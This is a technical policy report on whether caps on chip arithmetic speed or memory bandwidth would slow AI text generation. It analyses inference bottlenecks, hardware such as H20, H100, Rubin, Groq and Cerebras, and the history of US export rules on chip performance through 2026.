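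The H100's ridge point for 16-bit arithmetic is 295, so reading still narrowly limits this kind of attention. A throttle would start to slow it after cutting arithmetic to 82 percent of full speed. The H20's ridge point is 37, so on that chip the arithmetic takes 6.5 times as long as the reading. Unlike the crossover for weights, this balance doesn't depend on the batch size, because each request adds both its own cache to read and its own arithmetic.

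Other models fall in between. The next table uses the operation and byte counts from *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, all at 8 bits. The paper's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 512 operations per byte instead of 484 because it counts all 576 numbers in both steps of latent attention.

| Model | Attention operations per byte of cache | Attention slows when an H100's arithmetic falls below |
|---|---|---|
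| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | 87% of peak |
| Kimi K2 | 256 | 43% |
| Step-3 | 128 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 | 3% |

Kimi K2 has the same cache as DeepSeek-V3 but half as many heads, so its attention does half as much arithmetic on each byte.

Erdil expects that arithmetic will often limit models with latent attention at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. This seems stricter than the calculation above because his long-context estimates assume that a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, which multiplies the arithmetic per cached byte.

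Whether arithmetic is the limit also depends on how an operator divides the model among chips. In *FlashMLA-ETAP*, Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on a single server of eight H20s, with 16 heads on each chip. Every chip reads the whole cache but does only an eighth of the arithmetic, or 30 operations per byte, which is just below the H20's ridge point. With existing software, the actual work rose to 121 operations per byte because the chip's matrix instructions pad 16 rows to 64. Dege and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that the long context filled the rows instead. At 64,000 tokens and 16 requests, attention ran 2.78 times as fast. The gain would be 3.3-fold if the change removed all the padding and reading became the limit. The measured gain is close to that, so arithmetic had probably been the main limit before. A regulator who tested a throttle with the older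 software would have overestimated its effect on a single stream.

### How much of the H20's deficit comes from attention?

Latent attention explains part of the H20's weak results with large batches, but probably less than half. Ant Group's H20s used 1.40 ms of chip time per output token, compared with 0.46 ms for the H100s in LMSYS's closest comparison. At 4,096 tokens of context, attention takes about 70 billion operations per token. These take an H20 at least 0.47 ms with 16-bit arithmetic, while an H100 takes 0.09 ms to read the cache. That difference accounts for about 40 percent of the gap in chip time, or about 20 percent if attention runs at 8 bits.

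The rest of the model's arithmetic accounts for another 22 percent. The remainder must come from communication, from the smaller group of chips in Ant Group's system, and from software that runs below peak speed. Slow software can also lengthen the attention calculation, so attention's real share could be higher. However, Dege and colleagues put it at only about 30 percent of a decode pass on one H20 server, with 16 requests of 16,000 tokens. Even if attention took no time, that server would still need about 70 percent as long for each token.

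Newer hardware makes arithmetic less likely to be the limit. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) give Nvidia's Rubin a ridge point of 758 operations per byte at 8 bits. In the three recent models they examined, only prefill exceeded this, and every part of decode fell well below it. The feed-forward layers would have needed batches in the hundreds to reach it during decode, which is too many for the paper's target speeds. Even DeepSeek-V3's attention would slow only if a throttle removed about a third of Rubin's arithmetic speed. A percentage cut that works on an H100 may therefore have much less effect on its successors.

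### Which aims would an arithmetic throttle serve?

An arithmetic throttle is best suited to limiting the total output of a busy data centre, where large batches and a steady stream of new prompts leave little spare arithmetic capacity. It also slows systems that must read a lot of new material, such as an agent searching unfamiliar documents, because prefix caching doesn't help with text the model hasn't already processed.

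An arithmetic throttle is a poor way to limit the speed of one agent. An operator who wants a fast agent can give it its own chips, keep its cache in memory and choose a model whose attention needs little arithmetic. Based on measurements of padding on real chips, the throttle would have to cut arithmetic to between 4 and 8 percent of full speed before such an agent wrote more slowly. At that level, prefill takes 12 to 25 times as long, so a 50,000-token prompt that an H100 processes in 3.5 seconds would take 44 to 88 seconds. Ordinary services would lose most of their capacity before the agent's writing slowed.

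## How would software and chips adapt to a cap?

Operators short of memory bandwidth can often use spare arithmetic to read less data per token, and those short of arithmetic can choose models and chips that need less of it. Engineers already do both to save money, so operators could respond to a cap in the same ways.

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) lists three ways to ease a shortage of bandwidth during decode: larger batches, faster memory and fewer bytes per step. Larger batches don't speed up output for any single user, and a bandwidth cap would rule out faster memory, so the main way left to make an agent fast would be to read fewer bytes per step.

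### Storing and reading less

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The 70-billion-weight model takes 70 GB at 8 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. An H100 can read the smaller version in 10.4 ms instead of 20.9 ms, which raises the limit for one user from 48 to 96 tokens per second. If a throttle halved the chip's bandwidth, switching from 8 to 4 bits would bring the limit back to 48.

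Rounding the weights can make a model less accurate, but the loss may be small. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* describes a system that stores DeepSeek-R1's weights at 4 bits and its KV cache at 8 bits. The system scored 57.2 percent on LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, compared with the model's official score of 56.7 percent. The 8-bit cache takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so twice as many tokens fit in the same memory.

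Quantisation usually increases speed by less than it reduces the bytes read. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) found in *RPU* that four H100s used only 32 percent of their peak bandwidth while decoding a 70-billion-weight model for 32 requests. In separate tests, an H100 reached full bandwidth only when an operation read more than about 1 GB, and most of a model's matrices are smaller than that. Quantisation shrinks them further, so fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

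Quantising weights doesn't always reduce the arithmetic. Cerebras stores the weights of the language model Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits but calculates at 16 bits. Quantisation helps under an arithmetic cap only if the chip calculates faster at lower precision and the cap allows the higher speed.

Developers can also reduce how much of the KV cache the model reads. Tschand and colleagues describe three recent models that do this in different ways:

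- Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers. Ten of them read the whole context, and the other 50 read only the latest 1,024 tokens.
- Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers. Twelve read the whole context, and the others keep a summary of fixed size.
- GLM-5.2 scans a compressed index of the whole context and then reads the full entries for only 2,048 tokens.

At 100,000 tokens of context, Gemma 4 reads about 1.05 million cache entries per step, compared with 6 million if all 60 layers read the full context. Reading fewer entries also reduces the arithmetic needed for attention, so designs like this would weaken a cap on either memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed. However, developers generally have to build them in during training, whereas an operator can quantise a finished model.

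### Checking several tokens in one pass

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own and discards the rest. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. Either way, each pass produces at least one token.

Suppose there are k drafts, and the large model accepts each with probability a, provided that it has accepted all the earlier ones. It then keeps the first draft with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on:

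> expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

| Acceptance probability | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

With an acceptance probability of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, the H100 reads the large model's weights once for every 3.4 tokens instead of once per token. It processes five tokens to produce those 3.4, so the arithmetic per token rises by about half. For a single user this adds almost no time, because the arithmetic for five tokens takes 0.35 ms, while reading the weights takes 20.9 ms. If the draft model has a billion weights, its four passes add 1.2 ms, and the user gets up to 152 tokens per second instead of 48.

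The extra arithmetic may even be free, because the drafts can occupy rows that an H100 would otherwise pad with zeros.

A throttle would have to cut this chip's bandwidth to about a third to bring the user back to 48 tokens per second. But an operator who already uses speculative decoding can't gain from it a second time.

### Measured gains and their limits

LMSYS tested speculative decoding on Nvidia's GB300, with prompts of 128,000 tokens and three draft tokens per pass. The model produced an average of 2.37 tokens per pass, which corresponds to an acceptance probability of about 0.66. Each user's speed rose from 23 to 43 tokens per second, while throughput per GPU barely changed, from 226 to 224 tokens per second. Since throughput is the number of requests multiplied by the speed of each, the faster system must have had about half as many requests in progress. The smaller batch probably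 explains part of the gain in speed per user.

The gain can be larger for a single request. Speculative decoding made generation about four times as fast on the 16 H20s that ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Adiletta and colleagues write that speculative decoding works only with small batches, and the step-time formula shows why. With four drafted tokens, each request needs five tokens' worth of arithmetic per pass, so for the dense 70-billion-weight model on an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit at 59 requests instead of 295. Speculative decoding lowers total output above about 200 requests, and by a third from 295 requests on. Ant Group saw a similar effect on its H20s, where longer drafts raised speed with one request per chip but cut throughput with 32.

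These thresholds leave out the KV caches. Each pass reads a request's cache only once to check all its drafts, so the method works with larger batches when contexts are long. A bandwidth throttle also lets it work with larger batches, because more arithmetic capacity sits idle. Cutting the H100's bandwidth to a quarter would make both thresholds four times as high.

In a mixture-of-experts model, drafted tokens may use different experts, so checking them together can require reading more weights. For one request, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 37 GB of 8-bit weights per token. If expert choices are independent across tokens, a pass over five tokens reads about 113 GB. The pass reads three times the data and produces 3.4 times the tokens, so the gain is only 10 percent before counting the time to draft. A batch of 64 requests uses 87 percent of the experts even with one token per request. Checking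 five tokens per request adds only 15 percent to the weights read, so the gain is almost threefold.

The fourfold gain on the H20s is well above what this calculation allows for a single request. Delays between chips probably explain much of the difference, because each pass incurs them only once, however many tokens it checks. Neighbouring tokens may also tend to use the same experts.

### Diffusion language models

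A diffusion language model drafts many tokens at once and then refines them together over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Ma and Patterson list diffusion among the trends that make inference more demanding, and it is the only one on their list that needs more arithmetic but not more memory or faster links between chips.

Suppose a diffusion model with 70 billion 8-bit weights writes 32 tokens in eight rounds on an H100. The chip reads the weights eight times instead of 32, as it would to write one token at a time, so the reads take 167 ms instead of 669 ms. But it processes all 32 tokens in every round, so it does eight times as much arithmetic, which takes 18 ms instead of 2.3 ms. If we leave out attention, the user gets about 190 tokens per second instead of 48.

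Compared with an ordinary model, this model would be much less sensitive to a bandwidth cap and more sensitive to an arithmetic cap. An arithmetic throttle would start to slow it at 11 percent of the chip's peak, compared with 0.3 percent for ordinary decode. The benefit shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the model needed 32 rounds to write equally good text, it would read as much data as an ordinary model and do 32 times the arithmetic.

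At least one large buyer is still investing heavily in ordinary decode. Ali and colleagues report that OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, whose chips are best at generating text one token at a time.

### When arithmetic is scarce

Under an arithmetic cap, operators would favour models that do less arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a mixture of experts that does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. This also saves arithmetic during prefill, where the cap has the most effect. Yuan and Long observe that most leading open models are already mixtures of experts, so operators who run them would gain only from even sparser designs.

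Operators could also keep more input in the cache and serve smaller batches on more chips. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that agents already reuse so much cached input that prefill has become cheaper, while decode costs have stayed the same. An arithmetic cap would give operators another reason to reuse cached input.

Chip designers could go further and leave out arithmetic units that decode doesn't need. SPAD's simulated decode chip does this moderately. Adiletta and colleagues' more radical design, the RPU, divides the processor into many small dies. Memory connects along a die's edges, and splitting the same area into smaller dies creates more edge, about 600 mm in total compared with 60 mm on an H100. The RPU gives 70 to 80 percent of its power to memory, compared with 30 to 40 percent in current AI chips. No one has built it, but in simulation it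 produced answers from Llama 3 405B up to 45 times as fast as an H100 system with the same power limit.

Yuan and Long recommend the HTX-301, a cheaper and slower decode chip from Skymizer. It uses ordinary DDR5 memory and is made with an old 28-nanometre process. A $28,000 server with 16 of these chips runs DeepSeek-R1 for two users at 20.3 tokens per second each. The server has about half the memory bandwidth of one H100 but only 6 percent of its 16-bit arithmetic speed. A FLOP/s limit strict enough to affect this server would make GPUs almost useless for prefill.

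### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras take the opposite approach to the HTX-301 and pay for as much bandwidth as possible. Their chips keep the weights in SRAM on the processor. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's design, which is now part of its product line. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips.

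| | Memory for weights | Bandwidth, TB per second | Ridge point, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, with HBM | 288 GB | about 20 | 758 |
| Groq 3, one chip | 0.5 GB | 150 | 8.2 |
| Groq 3 LPX, rack of 256 chips | 128 GB | 40,000 | 8.2 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 | 0.74 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo, one wafer | 44 GB | 43,200 | about 0.7 |

Yuan and Long give the WSE-3 a ridge point of 6, using the arithmetic speed that Cerebras advertises. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that this speed assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. Without that assumption, the chip performs 15.6 quadrillion operations per second instead of 125 quadrillion, and its ridge point falls to 0.74.

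At 16 bits, decoding for a single user takes one operation per byte, slightly more than the wafer's ridge point. On paper, arithmetic therefore limits the wafer even with one user, so an arithmetic throttle would slow it immediately. The same work is hundreds of times below a GPU's ridge point.

In practice, neither arithmetic nor bandwidth accounts for most of the time. Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second, or 291 microseconds per token, on a Groq 3 LPX rack, with 100,000 tokens of context. Even if only one tray of eight chips worked at a time, reading 8-bit weights would take about 26 microseconds and the arithmetic about 6. Reading the cache can't explain the rest, because the speed was almost the same with 10,000 tokens of context. Much of the remaining time probably goes to passing results between chips.

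*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on an older Cerebras wafer, the WSE-2. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main operation in decode, ran 606 times as fast as on an Nvidia A100, but complete decode was only 39 times as fast and 1.7 times as energy-efficient. The paper attributes the difference to limits in the software, the hardware and the design of current models. The wafer generated 2,700 tokens per second for one request to an 8-billion-weight model.

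A clock limit would probably slow a wafer much more than a GPU. A GPU's HBM keeps its full speed when the cores slow down, but a wafer's SRAM slows down with its cores. Xie and colleagues explain that Cerebras made its newest system, the CS-4, by running the CS-3's silicon at twice the clock speed, which doubled both arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Cerebras (2026) says the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3. If doubling the clock nearly doubles generation speed, halving the clock should nearly halve that speed.

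### Is SRAM too small?

Large models need a lot of SRAM hardware just to hold their weights. Llama 3 70B takes four wafers. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1, at about 400 GB with 4-bit weights, would need about 1,700 first-generation Groq chips or nine wafers. With Groq 3, the same weights would fill 800 chips, or just over three racks. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a context of a million tokens would need at least about 20 Cerebras systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They put the cost at more than $20 million.

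GPUs offer far more memory for the money than Cerebras systems. In their May article, Xie and colleagues treat 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems as costing the same as five GB300 racks. The CS-3 systems have about 1 TB of SRAM in total, and the racks have 100 TB of HBM. Agents need this capacity for their caches. In about 432,000 requests the team collected from coding agents, the median input was 96,300 tokens, and almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the longest context Cerebras then offered publicly.

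Newer manufacturing won't fit much more SRAM on a wafer. Cerebras went from 18 to 40 GB between its first and second generations, but reached only 44 GB with the third. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and they already cover half of the wafer.

Manufacturers have responded by pairing SRAM chips with chips that use HBM. Nvidia describes three ways to combine a Groq 3 LPX rack with Rubin GPUs:

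- The GPUs do the prefill and send the KV cache to the Groq chips, which do all of the decode.
- The GPUs keep the cache and calculate attention, and the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers.
- The Groq chips draft tokens with a small model, and the GPUs check them with the large one.

Sending the cache between machines takes little time if the model compresses it. LMSYS gives about 35 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-R1, so a cache of 128,000 tokens is 4.5 GB. Sending it to a CS-3 wafer would take about 30 ms, even though the wafer's external links carry only 150 GB per second.

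Running attention and the feed-forward layers on separate chips keeps the growing cache out of SRAM, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer. Tschand and colleagues propose reducing the number of exchanges by also moving the parts of attention that read a fixed amount of data to the SRAM chips. In their model of a Rubin and Groq system, the maximum speed per user is 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the best alternative. They also ran the method on modified B200s and estimated 31 to 56 percent more tokens per unit of energy than the best GPU-only arrangement. They haven't tested it on real SRAM chips.

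Pairing GPUs with Groq chips handles the cache better than the weights. A model with two trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at 4 bits, so its feed-forward layers alone would fill most of eight Groq 3 racks. Using the Groq chips only for drafting avoids this, but the GPUs still have to read the large model's weights from HBM, so a cap on HBM bandwidth would slow that arrangement directly. A system that keeps all of decode in SRAM would escape a cap that counted only off-chip memory.

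Xie and colleagues also object that a buyer of paired systems fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware at purchase, but the workload changes. Reasoning models increased the need for decode, and caching by agents later reduced the need for prefill. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them between prefill and decode.

By late 2026, several companies had committed to paired systems anyway. Nvidia announced in August that the Groq 3 LPX was in full production, with Nebius as its first cloud customer. Cerebras planned to ship the first CS-4s in the same quarter and pair them with chips from AMD and Amazon. On 1 December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would also work together. According to *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026), Nvidia's GB300 racks process the prompts and CS-3 wafers generate the tokens, and the first customers have begun using the combination.

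The size of these systems' speed advantage over GPUs is less certain. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user for GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4, up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems. Xie and colleagues expect about 4,000 on the largest models and assume that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can't exceed 200. Both assumptions look too favourable to Cerebras. VentureBeat reports close to 1,000 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware with speculative decoding, and that result suggests about 2,000 on a CS-4. The B300, a Blackwell GPU, has reached 384 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that the CS-4 is roughly five times as fast.

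OpenAI has also used GPUs for a very fast service. Yang, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, cites a CNBC report that OpenAI chose Nvidia GPUs over Cerebras chips for the "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, even though it is Cerebras's most important customer.

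## How have US export rules counted memory bandwidth?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting AI chips in October 2022, and the government has revised the rules' hardware parameters four times since. The rules did not count DRAM bandwidth at first. In 2024 BIS began to control the bandwidth of memory sold separately, and since 2025 the controls have also counted the bandwidth of finished AI chips.

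### The TPP of three chips

The rules measure arithmetic as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it multiplies. Only dense speeds count. If the result differs between precisions, the highest one applies. IFP lists three of the H20's speeds, which give:

- 8 bits: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- 16 bits: 148 × 16 = 2,368
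- 32 bits: 44 × 32 = 1,408

The H20's TPP is therefore 2,368. The table adds Nvidia's H200 and its AMD competitor, the MI325X.

| | 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, GB per second | Links to other chips, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | about 900 |

A threshold on TPP can easily separate the H20 from the H200, while a threshold on bandwidth will usually treat them alike.

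### Arithmetic and links, 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to China. Its stated concern was military use, including supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions and missiles. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and its links could carry at least 600 GB per second.

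The second test covered transfers to or from "integrated circuits other than volatile memories", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. DRAM is volatile, meaning it loses its contents without power, so the rule excluded DRAM traffic from the only bandwidth it measured. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* shows the same exclusion in a lower tier, which covered chips with 8 trillion operations per second or links of 150 GB per second.

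Because the rule restricted only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China by slowing just its links. In October 2023 BIS responded by dropping the test on links. A chip then required a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 package as an effort to close loopholes.

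Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. Its TPP was 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density was 9 percent below the 3.2 limit.

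The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones. It also required a chip with the H20's TPP to have a die larger than 740 square millimetres. A die that large has long edges for connecting memory, so a chip with low arithmetic speed can still have the fast memory that decode needs. Researchers at Princeton later simulated many designs that comply with the rules.

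### Memory as a component, 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set a threshold on DRAM bandwidth in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. HBM sold as a component needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of the memory package. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 7 GB per second per square millimetre, which is well above the limit.

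This control made it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to equip their own processors with HBM. It did not cover HBM already fixed in the same package as a processor. IFP notes that a buyer can't remove such memory and use it in another chip. The exemption therefore made sense if the aim was to hold back Chinese chip production, but it let Nvidia sell the same kind of memory to China inside an H20 without a licence.

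### The H20 letter, 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to its investors, the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Under this requirement, a finished chip could need a licence because of its DRAM bandwidth alone, however slow its arithmetic.

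The filing gives no figures. The H20's specifications imply about 4,000 GB per second for memory and 900 for links, but "combination thereof" could mean the sum of the two or some other formula, and a chip designer would need to know which.

The government justified the requirement by the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, which the export rules define by its arithmetic speed. The threshold is 200 petaFLOP/s (200,000 trillion operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach it, using the chip's speed of 74 trillion FLOP/s in a reduced 32-bit format. About 400 H100s would also reach it, but their total memory bandwidth would be an eighth of the H20s', so the definition is a poor measure of how fast a cluster can generate text.

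Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the letter, IFP had proposed two ways to bring inference chips under a permanent rule:

- Restrict any data-centre AI chip that contains HBM, if the HBM would need a licence when sold separately.
- Add memory bandwidth to TPP and performance density as a parameter for whole chips.

IFP considers the first option simpler, because BIS could reuse its existing definitions, and the second more flexible, because BIS could set a threshold and update it easily. The second also corresponds more closely to decode speed. The first would treat a chip with one stack of HBM like a chip with eight, and it would miss fast chips that use other kinds of memory. The April letter and the next rule were both closer to the second option.

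### A ceiling on DRAM bandwidth, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB per second for "total DRAM bandwidth". A chip below both ceilings still needs a licence for export to China, but officials review the application case by case. If a chip reaches either ceiling, they start with a presumption of refusal.

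| Rule | Parameters | H20 | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB per second | Below on TPP | Above both | Above both |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP with high performance density | Just below | Above | Above |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of HBM sold separately | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| April 2025 | The H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination | Covered | Above on memory | Above on memory |
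| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second | Below both | Below both | Below both |

The ceilings appear to have been set to fit existing products. The rule gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is 0.4 percent below the TPP ceiling and 8 percent below the bandwidth ceiling.

The bandwidth ceiling matters most for chips that nobody has made yet. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and reads about 8,000 GB per second, so it exceeds both ceilings. If Nvidia halved the B200's arithmetic speed and kept its memory, much as it did with the H20, the TPP would fall to about 18,000. That is below the TPP ceiling, but the chip would still exceed the bandwidth ceiling.

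For one user on one chip, only the bandwidth ceiling limits generation speed in practice. A chip at that ceiling takes 10.8 ms to read the weights of the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, so it generates at most 93 tokens per second. The H200 reaches 69 and the H20 57. A chip at the TPP ceiling performs 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for 18,750 tokens per second if memory didn't limit it.

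A 25 percent tariff on some imported chips began on the same day. It applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges, although Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes its thresholds as the same as the export rule's. One range covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, which fits the H200, and the other fits the MI325X. A chip with slightly slower memory than the H200 would avoid the tariff, so these ranges identify particular products rather than limit performance.

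### What counts as DRAM bandwidth?

The January rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the "aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second" between the chip and its DRAM, "including copackaged DRAM ICs and non-copackaged DRAM ICs" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The definition therefore covers both HBM beside the processor and ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board.

SRAM on the processor die does not count toward the DRAM bandwidth ceiling. One Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150,000 GB per second, 23 times that ceiling. Its ridge point of 8.2 operations per byte implies a TPP of about 9,800. On these two parameters, the Groq 3 would qualify for case-by-case review, even though it is one of the fastest decode chips available. It might fail another condition, because the rule's summary limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. A Cerebras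 WSE-3 also has no DRAM bandwidth on the wafer, but its dense 16-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 250,000, far above the TPP ceiling.

The definition also leaves out DRAM that the chip reaches through its links to other devices, provided that the traffic counts as "interconnect bandwidth". Any other DRAM traffic must count as DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is located, so a designer can't keep memory out of both measures. But the rule limits DRAM bandwidth and not interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could lower the limited figure by moving some memory behind the links. The gain would be modest for an H200, whose links carry less than a fifth as much data as its memory. Memory in the same package doesn't qualify for the exception, because interconnect bandwidth excludes connections within a package.

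The rules also leave unclear whether DRAM bandwidth means rated or measured speed. They specify the theoretical maximum for TPP, but their definition of DRAM bandwidth doesn't mention peak or sustained speed. Liu's basic tests reached 81 percent of the H20's rated bandwidth. If officials accepted measured figures, a chip rated at 8,000 GB per second could, at the same ratio, test at 6,480 and pass.

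Memory capacity has no ceiling either, but exporters must report it, along with TPP, both kinds of bandwidth and peak power consumption.

### The position in December 2026

The January rule has led to few sales. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. By then China was also deciding on imports case by case, and most of the chips the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

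On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The US had not withdrawn its permission for the sales (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). China's import decisions and Nvidia's own choice have therefore limited H200 sales more than the two ceilings have.

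H20 sales collapsed in 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 revenue of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, and a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Two quarters later, Nvidia reported H20 revenue of about $50 million. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It concerns data centres abroad that sell computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and aims to keep those companies from getting enough to train or run advanced models. Although that aim includes inference, the rule's threshold counts only arithmetic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote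 Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

That threshold equals about 758 H200s, with a combined memory bandwidth of 3,600 TB per second, or about 333 B200s, with 2,700 TB per second. It would also allow about 5,070 H20s with 20,000 TB per second, more than five times as much as the H200s. But the rule may not count H20s, because it covers chips in the export category for advanced processors, and IFP places the H20 in a lower category.

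BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres among the points companies should address. For now, US rules use DRAM bandwidth to decide which chips may go to China, but not how much computing power Chinese companies may rent abroad.

### From a sales threshold to a throttle

Some of this wording would also suit a throttle. The January rule limits both arithmetic and memory, so a manufacturer can't comply by cutting only the cheaper of the two. The requirement to count all DRAM traffic under one heading or the other would be useful in any bandwidth cap.

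The October 2022 rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" links above the threshold, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by shipping a fast chip with a slow software setting that the buyer could change. A regulator would need to apply the same principle to a throttle that relies on firmware, because the throttle would do little if an operator could load different firmware.

The rule's testing requirement would work less well for a throttle. Under the January rule, an independent US laboratory must confirm a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity before export, and it may test a sample from each batch. This is reasonable for a fixed design, because the hardware won't get faster after the test. But a throttle must keep working for years in a data centre that its owner controls, and one test before delivery can't show that it will.

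The April 2025 letter stopped new shipments but did not slow the H20s already in China, which IFP estimated at roughly one million. The November 2026 rule goes further, because a data centre may need a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips. But the rule restricts who may use the chips and how many, not how fast the chips generate text.

A limit of 6,500 GB per second would therefore have a different effect as a throttle than as an export ceiling. The export ceiling does not restrict an H200, or a Rubin GPU that stays in the United States. A throttle at that level would not affect the H200 either, but it would cut Rubin's bandwidth of about 20,000 GB per second by two-thirds.

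Gaps in a definition also matter more for a throttle than for an export rule. An official who reviews an export application can refuse a chip that is within the numerical limits but has very high SRAM bandwidth. A throttle applies its limit automatically, so anything the designers leave out of the definition stays unrestricted until someone changes the mechanism.

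## Which hardware parameters must a rate throttle constrain?

To slow one agent's writing, a throttle has to limit the total bandwidth of whatever memory holds the model's weights, across all the chips working on the same token. To reduce a busy data centre's total output, it also has to limit arithmetic speed. A cap on either also slows some work unrelated to language models.

| Parameter | What a cap slows most | What it mostly spares | Other work at risk |
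|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate | Prefill, training, decode with large batches | Decode for one user | Video games, dense scientific calculations |
| DRAM bandwidth | Decode for one user, throughput with long contexts | Prefill, much of training, chips that keep weights in SRAM | Scientific simulations, databases, ordinary server processors |
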